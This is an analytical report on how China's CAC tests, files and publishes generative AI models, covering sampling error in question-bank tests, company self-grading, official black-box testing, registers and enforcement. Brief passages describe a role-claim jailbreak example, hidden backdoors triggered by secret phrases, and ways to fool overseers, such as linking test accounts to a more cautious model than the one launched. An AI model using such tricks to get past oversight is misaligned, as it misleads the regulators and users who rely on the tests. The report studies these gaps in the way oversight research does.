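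A 1,000-question test can't rule out a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers. A fault that rare is tolerable if it is a rude remark about a province, but not if it is a working method for attacking a power grid. The test was clearly built to measure how often a model says forbidden things, and 1,000 questions are reasonable for that purpose.

Sampling error also makes the test imprecise near the pass mark. Suppose Lanting's planner gives exactly 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 88% to 92%. The planner's true rate of acceptable answers may be somewhat above or below the 90% pass mark.

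The refusal test uses only 300 questions, so its result is less certain. A model that refuses 285 of them scores 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 92% and 97%. Raising the pass mark to 97% lets the model answer only nine questions instead of 15. A model with a true rate of 95% would still pass in about one of every 15 random samples. If provincial offices do want 97%, a larger sample would help them more than raising the mark by two points.

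If the sample is random, 4,000 items are enough for training data. An observed rate of 96% is then accurate to about 0.6 percentage points either way, whether the full set contains a million items or a billion. But a set of a billion documents can meet the 98% mark even if 20 million of them contain one of the listed risks.

A model can also score well on average while failing every question on one subject. The minimum bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on revealing trade secrets, and a random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of them. If the planner failed all ten, it would lose one percentage point. Failing every question on a risk in the political group, where the minimum is 50 questions per risk, would lower the score by only about 2.5 points. The standard sets no pass mark for individual risks.

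These calculations assume that the test questions resemble what users will type. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft standard relied on simple questions and answers and didn't require testers to try to trick the model. The final text doesn't require such attempts in the question-bank tests either. In Bit Wise's invented example, a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then repeats foreign reports about them to a user who claims to be studying misinformation. Bit Wise adds that tricks this simple didn't work on commercial Chinese chatbots, partly because other filters surround the model and a refusal usually ends the conversation. But single ordinary questions, however many the company asks, can't reveal a fault that appears only after a long conversation or a secret phrase. Companies must look for hidden backdoors of this sort, but the standard's method for confirming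 that they looked is to read their technical plans and records.

### When the company writes and marks the test

In practice, Lanting would run the whole test itself. TC260-003 allowed companies to hire an outside assessor of their choice, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially none had. Because Lanting would be testing its own model, its score would be hard to interpret even if the company fabricated no results.

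The company writes the questions, so it decides how hard they are. "How do I overthrow the government?" and a subtle request for a separatist slogan can both count towards the same minimum. Lanting may also have trained its model on its own test questions. The 2025 standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it doesn't require them to use different questions for the final assessment. A model trained on the answers would do well on those 2,000 questions but might do much worse on new ones.

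The company also draws the sample. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time should fail, but it will pass by luck on about one in six random samples of 1,000 questions. If Lanting drew five samples from a very large question bank and reported the best one, its chance of passing would rise to about 60%. The dossier would contain only that sample, honestly graded, and an official could not see the other four.

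Grading matters even more. Suppose 14% of the planner's answers contain a listed risk, and the graders miss three in ten of these. They will record only 9.8% as bad, so a model whose true pass rate is 86% passes with 90.2%. Graders could easily miss that many when a risk is as vague as "violation of business ethics". Grading by software doesn't solve the problem if the company uses the same classifier to clean its training data, as the standard allows. Harmful content that the classifier misses then gets into the training data, and the classifier is likely to miss it again in the model's answers.

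A commercial chatbot is a model with filters around it. In its filing notice for Qianwen, Alibaba describes one filter that checks the user's input before it reaches the model and another that checks the output before the user sees it. The 90% mark applies to the model without its output filter, because the standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces directly, without further processing. If 85% of the planner's raw answers are acceptable and the output filter stops two-thirds of the rest, users see an acceptable result 95% of the time, but it would be false for Lanting to report 95% as the model's result. Officials could notice the difference by using the two kinds of test account on the Guangzhou list.

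Lanting does have reasons to test its model properly. It wants to pass the official testing that follows, and a chatbot that insults a national hero in its first week could hurt the company far more than a delayed launch would. These reasons are strongest for political content, where officials and users would quickly notice a failure. The company has less reason to check, for example, whether people consented to having their personal data in the training set, because those people will probably never find out.

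### False documents and hidden data

There is little direct evidence of falsified filings. Bit Wise wrote that companies could probably fake some of the documents and might train on forbidden data while concealing it from regulators. The point about data comes from L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, a 2024 podcast interview, L-Squared describes about five years of work at Chinese and Western companies there, most recently in cloud computing, and calls this "1 limited perspective". The host's summary is that the rules looked onerous on paper but seemed to be enforced only loosely. L-Squared knows the industry but does not claim to have prepared or inspected a filing. The interview makes concealment plausible but does not show how common it is.

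The motive is easier to establish. According to Bit Wise, developers already had trouble finding enough good training data, and Alibaba argued publicly in April 2024 for fewer controls on what goes into a model and more on what comes out. Several Chinese lawyers also said the requirements on tracing data and respecting intellectual property were hard to enforce. CSET raises a similar doubt about the final standard in the note to its 2026 translation, writing that fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the fast pace of model changes make it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures.

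Bit Wise replies that the possibility of faking does not make enforcement lax, since the authorities run their own tests before launch and may be stricter than the standard. This is a good reply for claims about the model's behaviour. If Lanting reported a refusal rate of 97% when the true rate was 80%, officials who put 100 comparable questions to the planner could expect about 20 answers, instead of the three implied by the reported rate. Lanting would then have to go through another round of testing and would not benefit from the false figure.

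The reply is much weaker for claims about how Lanting made the model. Two planners can give the same answers even if one company had licences and consent for its data and the other copied everything it could find. Testing may occasionally expose the second company, for instance if its planner recites a copyrighted guidebook, but usually it won't. To check Lanting's claims about its data, an official would need the collection records or the data itself. The Guangzhou guide requires information about the training data, but its list of materials doesn't include the records or the data.

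## What officials test themselves and how deep their review goes

Officials, or people working for them, test a model with their own questions before accepting a filing, usually more than once, according to press reports, interviews with lawyers and practical guides from 2024 to 2026. These sources differ on who does the testing, and none includes the questions. In 2024, Bit Wise found no official information about what the tests covered, but the insiders it cited all agreed that "content security", meaning control of forbidden speech, would be central.

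### Questions in a conference room

The Financial Times reported on 17 July 2024 that the CAC was requiring ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and other companies to undergo a review, according to people involved in the process. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the report at length. The testers ran batches of questions through each model, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special CAC team did the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed the first time. The reason "wasn't very clear", so the staff asked other companies for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

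*Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) and The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* both rely on the Financial Times for their descriptions of the same review, so the three articles count as one piece of reporting with anonymous sources. Bit Wise's interviews from April to June 2024 are better corroboration because the lawyers interviewed also described repeated rounds of testing and correction.

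The vague feedback given to the Hangzhou company may have made its second test more informative. A company that knows which 40 questions its model got wrong can train the model on those 40 answers. If it has to guess, it has more reason to improve the model across the whole subject. This benefit disappears if companies share the questions and officials reuse them.

Consultants who help companies with filings told the Financial Times that the CAC also limits how many questions a model may decline during the tests. The newspaper linked this to the 5% limit on refusing questions that a model should answer, but no account shows what limit officials apply in their own tests.

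### From the provincial office to the central CAC

Later documents indicate that provincial offices test models themselves, a point on which Bit Wise's sources disagreed. According to the Guangzhou city government's 2025 filing guide, the provincial office reviews the papers and runs a "technical test (security test)" before it sends an application to the central CAC. If the model does not pass, the company revises the papers or the model in line with the office's comments and resubmits. After receiving the application, the central CAC reviews the papers again and carries out a "technical review".

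The fullest account is *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a 2026 guide by the Zhiqing Rican team. The team is a private group supported by a Beijing legal society, a legal research institute and a company. It writes that the central CAC has experts examine the dossier and the model more thoroughly, asks the industry and police authorities for their views, and tests the model again. Consulting those authorities would explain the unnamed "relevant departments" in the CAC's notices.

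Central testing is less certain than provincial testing. Some of Bit Wise's sources implied that it happens by saying that provinces merely forwarded documents. But Guangzhou's "technical review" could also consist of experts reading the province's results.

The Zhiqing Rican team also says that the procedure varies by province. In Beijing, a company phones the municipal CAC office, emails a preliminary form and waits in a queue. The office then calls the company in for an assessment and provides the filing form only if the model passes. Guangdong also starts with a preliminary test, to which the company sends two or three people from its product, compliance and algorithm teams. In Zhejiang, Lanting would answer some initial questions about its holiday planner, then submit test accounts, electronic files and a disc. The office would comment on these before Lanting submitted the stamped version.

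After that, according to the team, the offices in Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu all test the model online or in person. The guide describes this step in nearly the same words for all four. The offices may work the same way, or the team may have used a standard paragraph where it lacked local knowledge. The distinctive details about Beijing and Guangdong are more convincing. If those details are right, a model from Guangdong goes through three tests: before the company receives the forms, during the provincial review and at the central CAC.

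Registered applications apparently undergo a test too. Both guides include a technical test by the provincial office, so local officials still have to do some work under the lighter procedure.

### Outside testers

A Shanghai procurement document, *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, which was online by May 2026, supports the lawyers who told Bit Wise about outside testing agencies, at least for one office. It sets out the work that a contractor must do for Shanghai's CAC office:

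- at least 28 security assessments of news services, apps that could mobilize the public, generative AI services and other new technology,
- at least two special technical tasks set by the office or its superiors,
- at least six rounds of support such as surveying local websites and apps and monitoring services already online,
- tools for testing models and for checking content,
- at least 12 person-months of staff based at the office, who answer calls about generative AI filings and help companies fill in the documents.

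The document is a call for bids, so it doesn't name the winner. None of the other accounts names a testing institution either.

The contract probably doesn't cover all of Shanghai's testing. It requires at least 28 assessments, which also have to cover services other than generative AI, while the Zhiqing Rican team counted 14 new filings from the city in September and October 2025, a rate of 84 a year. The contractor may do more than the minimum, and other contractors or the office's own staff may test the remaining models.

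One supplier would both assess models for the regulator and help companies prepare their filings. This is not necessarily corrupt, since the office may just want fewer bad applications, and the resident staff may never meet the testers. But a foreign government told that "the CAC tested this model" would want to know whether the tester also worked on the application.

The state had access to testing firms before the generative AI filing existed. Zhong Lun reported in 2023 that MIIT had recognised institutions to carry out its security assessments of telecoms businesses, and that the content of these assessments largely overlapped with what the CAC wanted from AI companies. There is no evidence that the CAC hired these institutions, though it could have. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers another set of tests, which companies sign up for separately from the filing.

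### How far officials can see into a model

The table ranks forms of access from shallowest to deepest. In black-box testing, the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs.

| Form of access | Does the CAC do it before accepting a filing? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Evidence that it does | Lawyers' accounts (2023, 2024), city guide (2025), practitioners' guide (2026) |
| Black-box testing | Evidence that it does | Interviews and press report (2024), city guide (2025), practitioners' guide (2026), Shanghai tender (online by May 2026) |
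| Inspecting filters and logs | Evidence that it receives keyword lists and, in Guangdong, can use the model without its filters; no evidence that it inspects filter software or logs | City guide (2025), practitioners' guide (2026) |
| Examining training data | Evidence that it reviews what companies write about their data; no evidence that it examines the data | Press report (2024), city guide (2025), practitioners' guide (2026) |
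| Examining weights and training records | No evidence that it does; some evidence that it did not receive code under the older algorithm filing | Carnegie study (2022), both guides |

The accounts without filters are the most useful thing officials are known to receive, because someone who sees a refusal through an ordinary account can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the question before it reached the model. In 2024, for example, most Chinese chatbots refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989. Baidu's Ernie suggested trying a different question, and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen replied that it had not yet learned how to answer.

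According to the Zhiqing Rican team, Guangdong asks for ten accounts with the company's safety checks and ten without filtering. Suppose officials put the same 100 dangerous questions to Lanting's planner through both kinds of account, and get two bad answers with the filters and 30 without. They would then know that the filters prevent most of the bad answers. This would matter if Lanting later published the model's weights, since anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filters.

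Officials may see more when they visit a company. The team in the Hangzhou conference room could have asked engineers to open the filter settings or show what the system had blocked. The employee called the visit an audit but described no such checks. Before launch, a service also has few user logs to inspect.

It is unclear whether officials inspect training data themselves. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, writes that the evaluation also examines training data and safety processes. This could mean that officials sample the data or that they read the company's own account of it. The published requirements suggest the second. According to the Zhiqing Rican team, the filing form requires the company to state the sources and size of its training data and whether it built on a model already filed. Some offices also ask the company to explain where the data came from and whether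 the company respected intellectual property.

The team warns companies against misdescribing their data in reports, and writes that filing with false documents can bring heavier penalties than not filing. This suggests that practitioners take the risk of detection seriously. But none of the three typical enforcement cases from 2025 in the guide involves false documents. Two involve services that skipped the procedure, and one involves websites that restored AI features after being ordered to remove them.

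Sheehan and Du found in 2022 that companies did not seem to hand over code in the algorithm filing. This is still the best direct evidence on whether officials examine weights and code. Neither of the later guides calls for weights, code or records of training runs. Officials could still request them in particular cases or download open-weight models, but there is no sign that they routinely do either.

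Without the weights, officials also have to trust that the test accounts connect to the model the public will use. Lanting could connect them to a more cautious version of the planner than the one it launches. If officials had a copy of the weights, they could compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with the fingerprint of the version Lanting runs. With accounts alone, they can only ask the public version the same questions later and look for differences in the answers.

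### Licence or registration

Bit Wise pointed out that two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy have described the procedure in opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld official acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

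Zhang's description is closer to the text of the law. The Interim Measures require an assessment and a filing but don't mention approval by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Her description also fits what is now called registration. The CAC reported 224 registrations and 133 filings for September and October 2026.

Sheehan's description fits the generative AI filing much better than Zhang's does. The Hangzhou company had to change its model before it could pass. Under Guangzhou's guide, the provincial office forwards an application only after the model passes its test, and a company that fails the central review has to file again. In the city of Beijing, a company can't get the filing form until officials have assessed its model. These steps would be unnecessary if officials only wanted a record of what companies claimed. Even registration is probably stricter than Zhang's description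 implies, since it seems to include a technical test.

Lanting may not launch its planner until officials are satisfied, so endless corrections would keep the planner off the market just as a refusal would. The Guangzhou guide also provides for models that do "not pass" at either level, so officials can turn a model down. The lawyer's remark to Bit Wise that a company can't really fail is therefore weaker support for Zhang than it may seem, even though one would expect a licensing authority to refuse some applicants. But there seems to be no final refusal that Lanting could challenge and outsiders could count.

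No failure rate exists. In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that only about 45% had completed the filing. Bit Wise warned against inferring a rejection rate from this figure. About 168 models had not completed the filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, perhaps without ever planning to launch them, so at least 108 of the models that had not completed the filing came from other developers. Some of these developers may have been waiting for an answer or correcting their models, while others may never have applied.

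The term "de facto licence" describes officials' control over a model's launch, not how much they examine before allowing it. They could keep a model off the market for months because of its answers about Xi Jinping without looking at its training data.

### Staff, skills and time

There is no public figure for how many people at the CAC review AI models. In 2022, Sheehan and Du doubted the agency's expertise but expected it to learn. They thought even a register with little information would show officials what they didn't know and give them a basis for demanding more. They compared this to early internet controls, which were clumsy but became effective over time. The CAC has since gained access to models through test accounts, so they were right at least that its demands would grow.

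The regulator's skills are probably uneven. Officials who have spent years policing online speech can judge an answer about Taiwan without knowing how a language model works, but checking whether a company removed personal data from a training set takes different skills. The Shanghai office wants its contractor to supply the tools for testing models, which suggests the office doesn't have enough of its own.

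The workload is easier to measure. September and October 2026 had 133 filings and 224 registrations, or 66.5 and 112 a month. The table compares these rates with earlier periods. The CAC published the underlying figures, which are reproduced by the Zhiqing Rican team, in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its later entry for March and April. The figures for November to December 2025 and for May to August 2026 come from subtracting cumulative totals.

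| Period | Completed filings per month | Completed registrations per month |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 36.5 | 17.5 |
| November–December 2025 | 68.5 | 64.5 |
| January–February 2026 | 24 | 23 |
| March–April 2026 | 36 | 24.5 |
| May–August 2026 | 61 | 50 |
| September–October 2026 | 66.5 | 112 |

The central CAC has recently been accepting many filings, though slightly fewer per month than at the end of 2025. Registrations at local offices have grown much faster, to more than six times the level of a year earlier.

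September and October 2026 had roughly 40 working days, so the central CAC completed a little over three filings a day. That would take four examiners if each filing needed one day of an examiner's time, or about 34 if each needed ten. A national regulator that can also hire contractors could have either number, so the number of filings doesn't show whether the review is shallow.

The same is true of particular checks. Suppose the central CAC put 1,000 questions to each of the 133 models and had people judge the answers at a rate of one a minute. Seven people could do this in 40 eight-hour days, and software could reduce the number further. Inspecting 4,000 items of each company's training data at the same speed would take another 28 people over the same period. That is more people, but still a manageable number. So if the CAC doesn't examine training data, a lack of staff isn't enough to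 explain why. It may not have asked for the data, or it may not care enough about what the data would show.

These estimates cover only completed filings. They leave out the provincial tests and the time spent on models that never pass, and the work would double if the average company needed two rounds of testing. Completed filings rose from 24 a month at the start of 2026 to more than 60 a month from May. Unless the CAC had spare capacity in the winter, it must have added staff or contractors, automated more of the work, or spent less time on each model.

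Officials are also under pressure to work quickly. In August 2024, Zhuang promised to streamline the filing and reduce its costs for companies. Earlier that year, the CAC had relaxed its security assessments for data exports, partly because it could not keep up with the applications, as Bit Wise noted. In February 2026, Beijing's city government announced that it had cut the average filing time to two months with the help of one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). It is unclear whether the two months include the central review. The shorter time could be due to better applications just as easily as to lighter testing.

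Provincial offices must also differ greatly in experience. Beijing's 216 filed models in February 2026 made up about 27% of the national total, and the city had added 33 since the start of December, or 11 a month. At that rate, an office can develop a routine, a set of questions and a sense of what a bad answer looks like, while one that sees two or three filings a year has to borrow these from elsewhere or rely on the central CAC.

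### Local governments that pay for success

Many local governments reward companies for completing the filing. The Zhiqing Rican team lists dozens of such policies. Hangzhou offers up to 500,000 yuan for a centrally filed model, based on what the company spent on testing and related work. Lanting could therefore recover some of its costs. Beijing's economic development zone pays 1 million yuan. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers a company up to 5 million yuan in total for filings and registrations.

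Xuhui also pays for help with the procedure. In November 2025, the district office that had issued the reward policy invited bids for a contract titled *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务*, worth up to 1.25 million yuan. The contractor would train local AI companies, coach them through filing and registration, and regularly test the security of their algorithms until the end of September 2026. The aim was to get every service that should file to do so. These tests serve the district's industrial policy and are separate from the CAC's official testing.

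The rewards don't prove that provincial offices go easy on local companies. A city's industry department may want more filed models while the local CAC office worries about being blamed for a chatbot that insults Xi. NetEase advises that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does, which suggests that caution sometimes outweighs the desire for more filings. The largest rewards also depend on a decision by the central CAC, not the local government.

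Local subsidies are more likely to weaken the checks that matter less to the party. A provincial office has a strong reason to catch political errors but much less reason to delay a subsidised company over the origin of its training data. The central CAC could correct this if its experts inspected the training data themselves, but the available accounts describe them only as reviewing the dossier and testing the model.

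## What is published, and how approved services are checked after launch

When the CAC accepts Lanting's holiday planner, it adds an entry to a public list. It keeps one list for algorithm filings and another for generative AI filings, and neither includes test results.

### Two public entries

*Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study by the research consultancy Trivium China, collects the entries that the CAC had published by April 2025 and reproduces several of them. One is an algorithm filing by DingTalk, Alibaba's business communication tool. According to Pi and colleagues, the public fields in such a filing are the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. DingTalk's algorithm produces minutes from the audio of video calls, and its filing number is 330110391028001240025. The first six digits are the government's code for Yuhang, a district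 of Hangzhou, and the "24" near the end is apparently the year.

Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, completed a generative AI filing with the number ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116. The number gives the province, the model's name in romanised Chinese ("Cainiao logistics large model") and a date, 16 January 2024. The public entry also names the company but adds little else. The more demanding procedure leaves a public record that is, if anything, shorter. It doesn't show how large the model is, what data Cainiao trained it on or which version officials tested.

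Some companies publish more on their own websites. The operator of Wanxiang, a tool that shows shoppers how clothes would look on them, explains the principle, mechanism, uses and purpose of each of its algorithms. It says its image generator extracts a user's facial features, generates a picture of the user in the chosen clothes and corrects the face. It also discloses that its text generator builds on Alibaba's open Qwen model and another model from Taobao. The official entry has no field for underlying models, although listing them would help anyone working out which services share a weakness. The operator also promises to respect users' permissions when it handles their faces, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

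### What the CAC keeps to itself

According to Guangzhou's filing guide, a company submits four main documents for an algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, an account of how it meets its responsibilities for algorithm security, a self-assessment and the text it proposes for its public entry. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC also receives, but does not publish, details of the data sources, the model's architecture, the measures against risks and the number of monthly users.

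For a generative AI filing, the CAC withholds

- the self-assessment, including the company's test scores,
- the test questions, keyword list and annotation rules,
- the results of official testing and the number of rounds it took,
- the changes that officials demanded and any conditions they attached to approval,
- the applications that officials turned down or companies abandoned.

It isn't even clear whether approvals ever come with conditions.

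There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Companies could train their models on published test questions, and a published keyword list would reveal what the state censors. But these reasons don't apply to pass rates, test dates or the versions tested. The Chinese scholar Liu Tianlong (2025) also criticises the lack of a proper disclosure mechanism for algorithm filings and the unclear limits on what companies must file, in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, published in the Nanjing Institute of Technology's social science journal.

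The format makes the lists harder to use. Pi and colleagues note that the CAC releases entries as Word documents and has no search page, so readers must download and combine the files themselves. The July 2026 notice on phone services circulated with its seven entries in an image. A determined researcher can work around this without much trouble, as Trivium's spreadsheet shows, but it is harder for a user who just wants to look up a number.

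Companies publish few safety test results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. In *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, which cites Reuters, China Economic Review (2026) summarises the findings. The researchers could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 releases, and nine of these had one by launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result that met this standard.

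These figures leave out private tests and everything in the CAC's files. A model with a long self-assessment and two rounds of official testing would still be among the 813 if its developer published nothing. The period also starts two years before the Interim Measures, so the 3.6% average may not reflect recent changes. The count is good evidence that the public can rarely check a Chinese developer's safety claims against published results, but it doesn't show how often developers test their models.

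### What a count of approvals can show

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes totals, which have grown quickly. In August 2024, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, said more than 180 models had been approved, according to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024). The later totals in the table are official figures reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's latest notice. The figures for the end of 2025 were calculated by subtracting later additions from later totals.

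| Date | Completed generative AI filings | Completed registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2024 | More than 180 | No figure |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the 22 months after the end of 2024, filings roughly quadrupled and registrations increased ninefold.

These totals are easy to confuse with the much larger number of algorithm filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* has 487 entries for a single batch of deep synthesis algorithms in August 2024, more than twice the number of models that Wang said had approval. By November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, and about 87% of the entries concerned generative AI. Anyone who claims that China has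 approved thousands of AI models is therefore probably counting algorithm filings, which Bit Wise's sources considered largely a formality.

Researchers get different numbers from the same public documents. Trivium counted 505 generative AI entries in April 2025, but the official total of filings on 31 March was 346, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The other 159 were probably registrations, since these rose from 105 to 233 in the first half of that year. Trivium also ranks Alibaba first among filers with 66 entries, while Pi and colleagues rank Tencent first with 33. Trivium counted each group's subsidiaries together, which explains at least part of the difference.

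The lists show which companies have brought AI services to the Chinese public and where those companies are located. Beijing had 325 filed services on 28 October 2026, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), about 26% of the national total. Trivium estimated that organisations with ties to the state had made about 22% of the entries it studied, and foreign companies 0.5%. A foreign government could use the lists to check whether a company had gone through the procedure at all.

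The number of filings doesn't show how many different models there are. Of Trivium's 3,739 entries, 971 include the words "large model", and Trivium suspects most of these are lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. If so, a fault in one base model could appear in many separately approved services.

A list entry also gives little information about capability. Pi and colleagues point out that DeepSeek first appeared in the algorithm list in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. Its name was public, but nothing in the published fields would have made its algorithm stand out from hundreds of others.

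The total also doesn't show how many approved services are still running. There were 988 filings at the end of June 2026. The CAC added 124 in July and August (程, 2026, *国家网信办：7至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*) and 133 in September and October. These add up to exactly 1,245, the official total. Either no company cancelled a filing in those four months or, more likely, the CAC doesn't subtract cancellations. The total is best read as the number of filings ever completed.

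A count of approvals without a count of refusals does not measure safety, because the same 1,245 approvals could come from a regulator that sent most models back several times or from one that accepted almost everything.

### The Chinese and British registers

Pi and colleagues compared China's system with the British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to find out what such registers do. They read 17 official documents from China and nine from Britain, including laws, templates and guidance. They compared these on aims, legal basis, scope, information required, and how the register publishes and updates its records. They also analysed the public entries in both registers. In their figures for China, they treat the various filing procedures as one system except where they clearly differ.

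| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Mainly companies offering algorithmic services to the public | Central government departments and some other public bodies |
| Official review | Required before a service can operate; includes testing for large models | None |
| Public record | A short summary | Detailed entries on the tool's purpose, model, data and risks |
| Access | Downloadable documents | Searchable website |
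| Size in 2025 | 5,822 algorithms | About 80 tools |
| Consequence of not submitting | Removal, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability | No formal penalty |

The study concludes that, besides informing the public, a register can control access to a market, let a government see how an industry is developing, and provide a structure to which officials can add new duties. China has used its system in all three ways. In 2025, for example, the government added its rules on labelling AI-generated content to the existing procedures.

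The British example shows the weakness of a public register without official checks. Two police forces published an entry for a tool that predicts the risk of further domestic abuse. The entry listed 46 risk factors that the tool uses and said that an impact assessment would follow before the forces deployed it. By 2025, the assessment was still missing, and Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on hold. Still, the entry was detailed enough for outsiders to notice the omission, which would be impossible with a Chinese entry.

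The comparison is somewhat uneven because Britain's register covers the government's own tools, while China's mostly covers private companies with trade secrets to protect. The study also examines how the systems are supposed to work. Pi and colleagues describe the Chinese system as one of regulatory verification, but acknowledge that they could not observe how officials verify submissions or whether those officials have the capacity to do so. The study is therefore strong evidence of what China requires and publishes, but weak evidence that officials verify what companies tell them.

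### Checks after launch

Users can check the filing number that Lanting must display against the public list, but a match shows only that the filing exists. In an October 2026 notice, Beijing also reminded companies to label AI-generated content.

App stores can make the same comparison on a larger scale. Some now require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app, according to Pi and colleagues. On 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, according to Han Kun's 2023 analysis of the filing rules. The store told developers that they lacked the permits required to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules. Checking for filing numbers is an efficient way to find missing paperwork and requires little work from the CAC, but a store that checks only the number doesn't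 find out how the model behaves.

Article 15 of the Interim Measures also requires providers to set up a complaint channel for users, and Article 18 gives users the right to report a service to the authorities. Complaints and reports help find faults that users can see, such as a defamatory answer or a missing label, but not the misuse of training data.

Article 19 requires a company under inspection to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithm works, and to provide the technical and data support that officials need. This gives the CAC a legal basis for going beyond black-box testing. How often it does so is much less clear, because published accounts of enforcement describe missing filings and labels, not inspections of data.

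Enforcement often comes in campaigns. The CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026 and made missing filings and registrations a priority in the first phase. Zhu and Lü report that in this phase officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over six million pieces of illegal or harmful information, acted against 26,000 accounts and took 1,300 AI products off sale.

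The first of these figures is almost nine times the number of filings and registrations completed by the end of June. It mixes different kinds of violations, and a single platform can host thousands of agents made by its users, so it doesn't mean that officials found 14,000 companies that had skipped the procedure. It does suggest that a large part of China's AI market was outside the filing system or breaking other rules. For a foreign government, this means that a statement about filed services may not cover everything the Chinese public uses.

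When officials find a violation, they can summon the company's managers for a talk, which lets them demand changes without a formal penalty. Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. Large companies probably fear removal from the market most, since they would immediately lose the service's revenue.

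### What companies are punished for

In the case that Zhu and Lü describe most fully in their August 2026 article, a company had added a question-answering function to its product by connecting it to another company's filed model. It assumed that the model's filing covered its product. During a special inspection of generative AI services, the local CAC office found that the company had not completed a required filing or registration, and told it to do so and correct the problem. Zhu and Lü don't name the company or mention a fine, and nothing in their account suggests that the product's answers were harmful or that the company had deceived anyone.

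In a November 2025 case, the authorities took action against a group of apps that violated the rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to a *People's Daily* headline that Pi and colleagues cite. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) lists labelling requirements among the main reasons for stricter enforcement this year. Officials can easily check for labels by opening an app, generating a picture and seeing whether the label appears.

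Banned content is prominent in the campaign totals, but the six million deleted items are weak evidence about the models because people may have posted many of them on ordinary platforms.

None of these cases, nor the three from 2025 in the Zhiqing Rican team's guide, involves a false statement to the regulator. No published case from 2025 or 2026 has come to light in which the CAC punished a company for inventing a test score, hiding the source of its data or filing one model and launching another. Such a case would matter most to a foreign government, because it would show that officials had checked a company's claim against the facts and found a difference.

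This may be because companies rarely lie, officials rarely look, or the CAC handles such cases without publishing them. Officials may also treat a false statement as a mistake to correct before approval. Sabio's example of a safeguard that appears in the self-assessment but not in the test version would fit this explanation, since it led to a delay and not a penalty. If officials do handle false statements this way, they would catch some of them without leaving a public record.

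The CAC could estimate how many dossiers contain false statements by checking a random sample against companies' internal records. If it checked 100 and found no false statements, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all dossiers contained one that such a check would reveal. The absence of published cases doesn't support a similar estimate, because nobody outside the government knows how many dossiers officials have checked this way.

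Article 33 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms lets the CAC cancel an algorithm filing that a company obtained by hiding facts or submitting false documents. In serious cases, the CAC can also fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum is a tenth of the 1 million yuan that Beijing's economic development zone pays for a completed generative AI filing, so the fine alone would hardly deter a company. The threat of losing the filing would be a much stronger deterrent, but only if the company thought officials were likely to discover the lie.

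## Dangerous capabilities and unreleased models: what the filing does not cover

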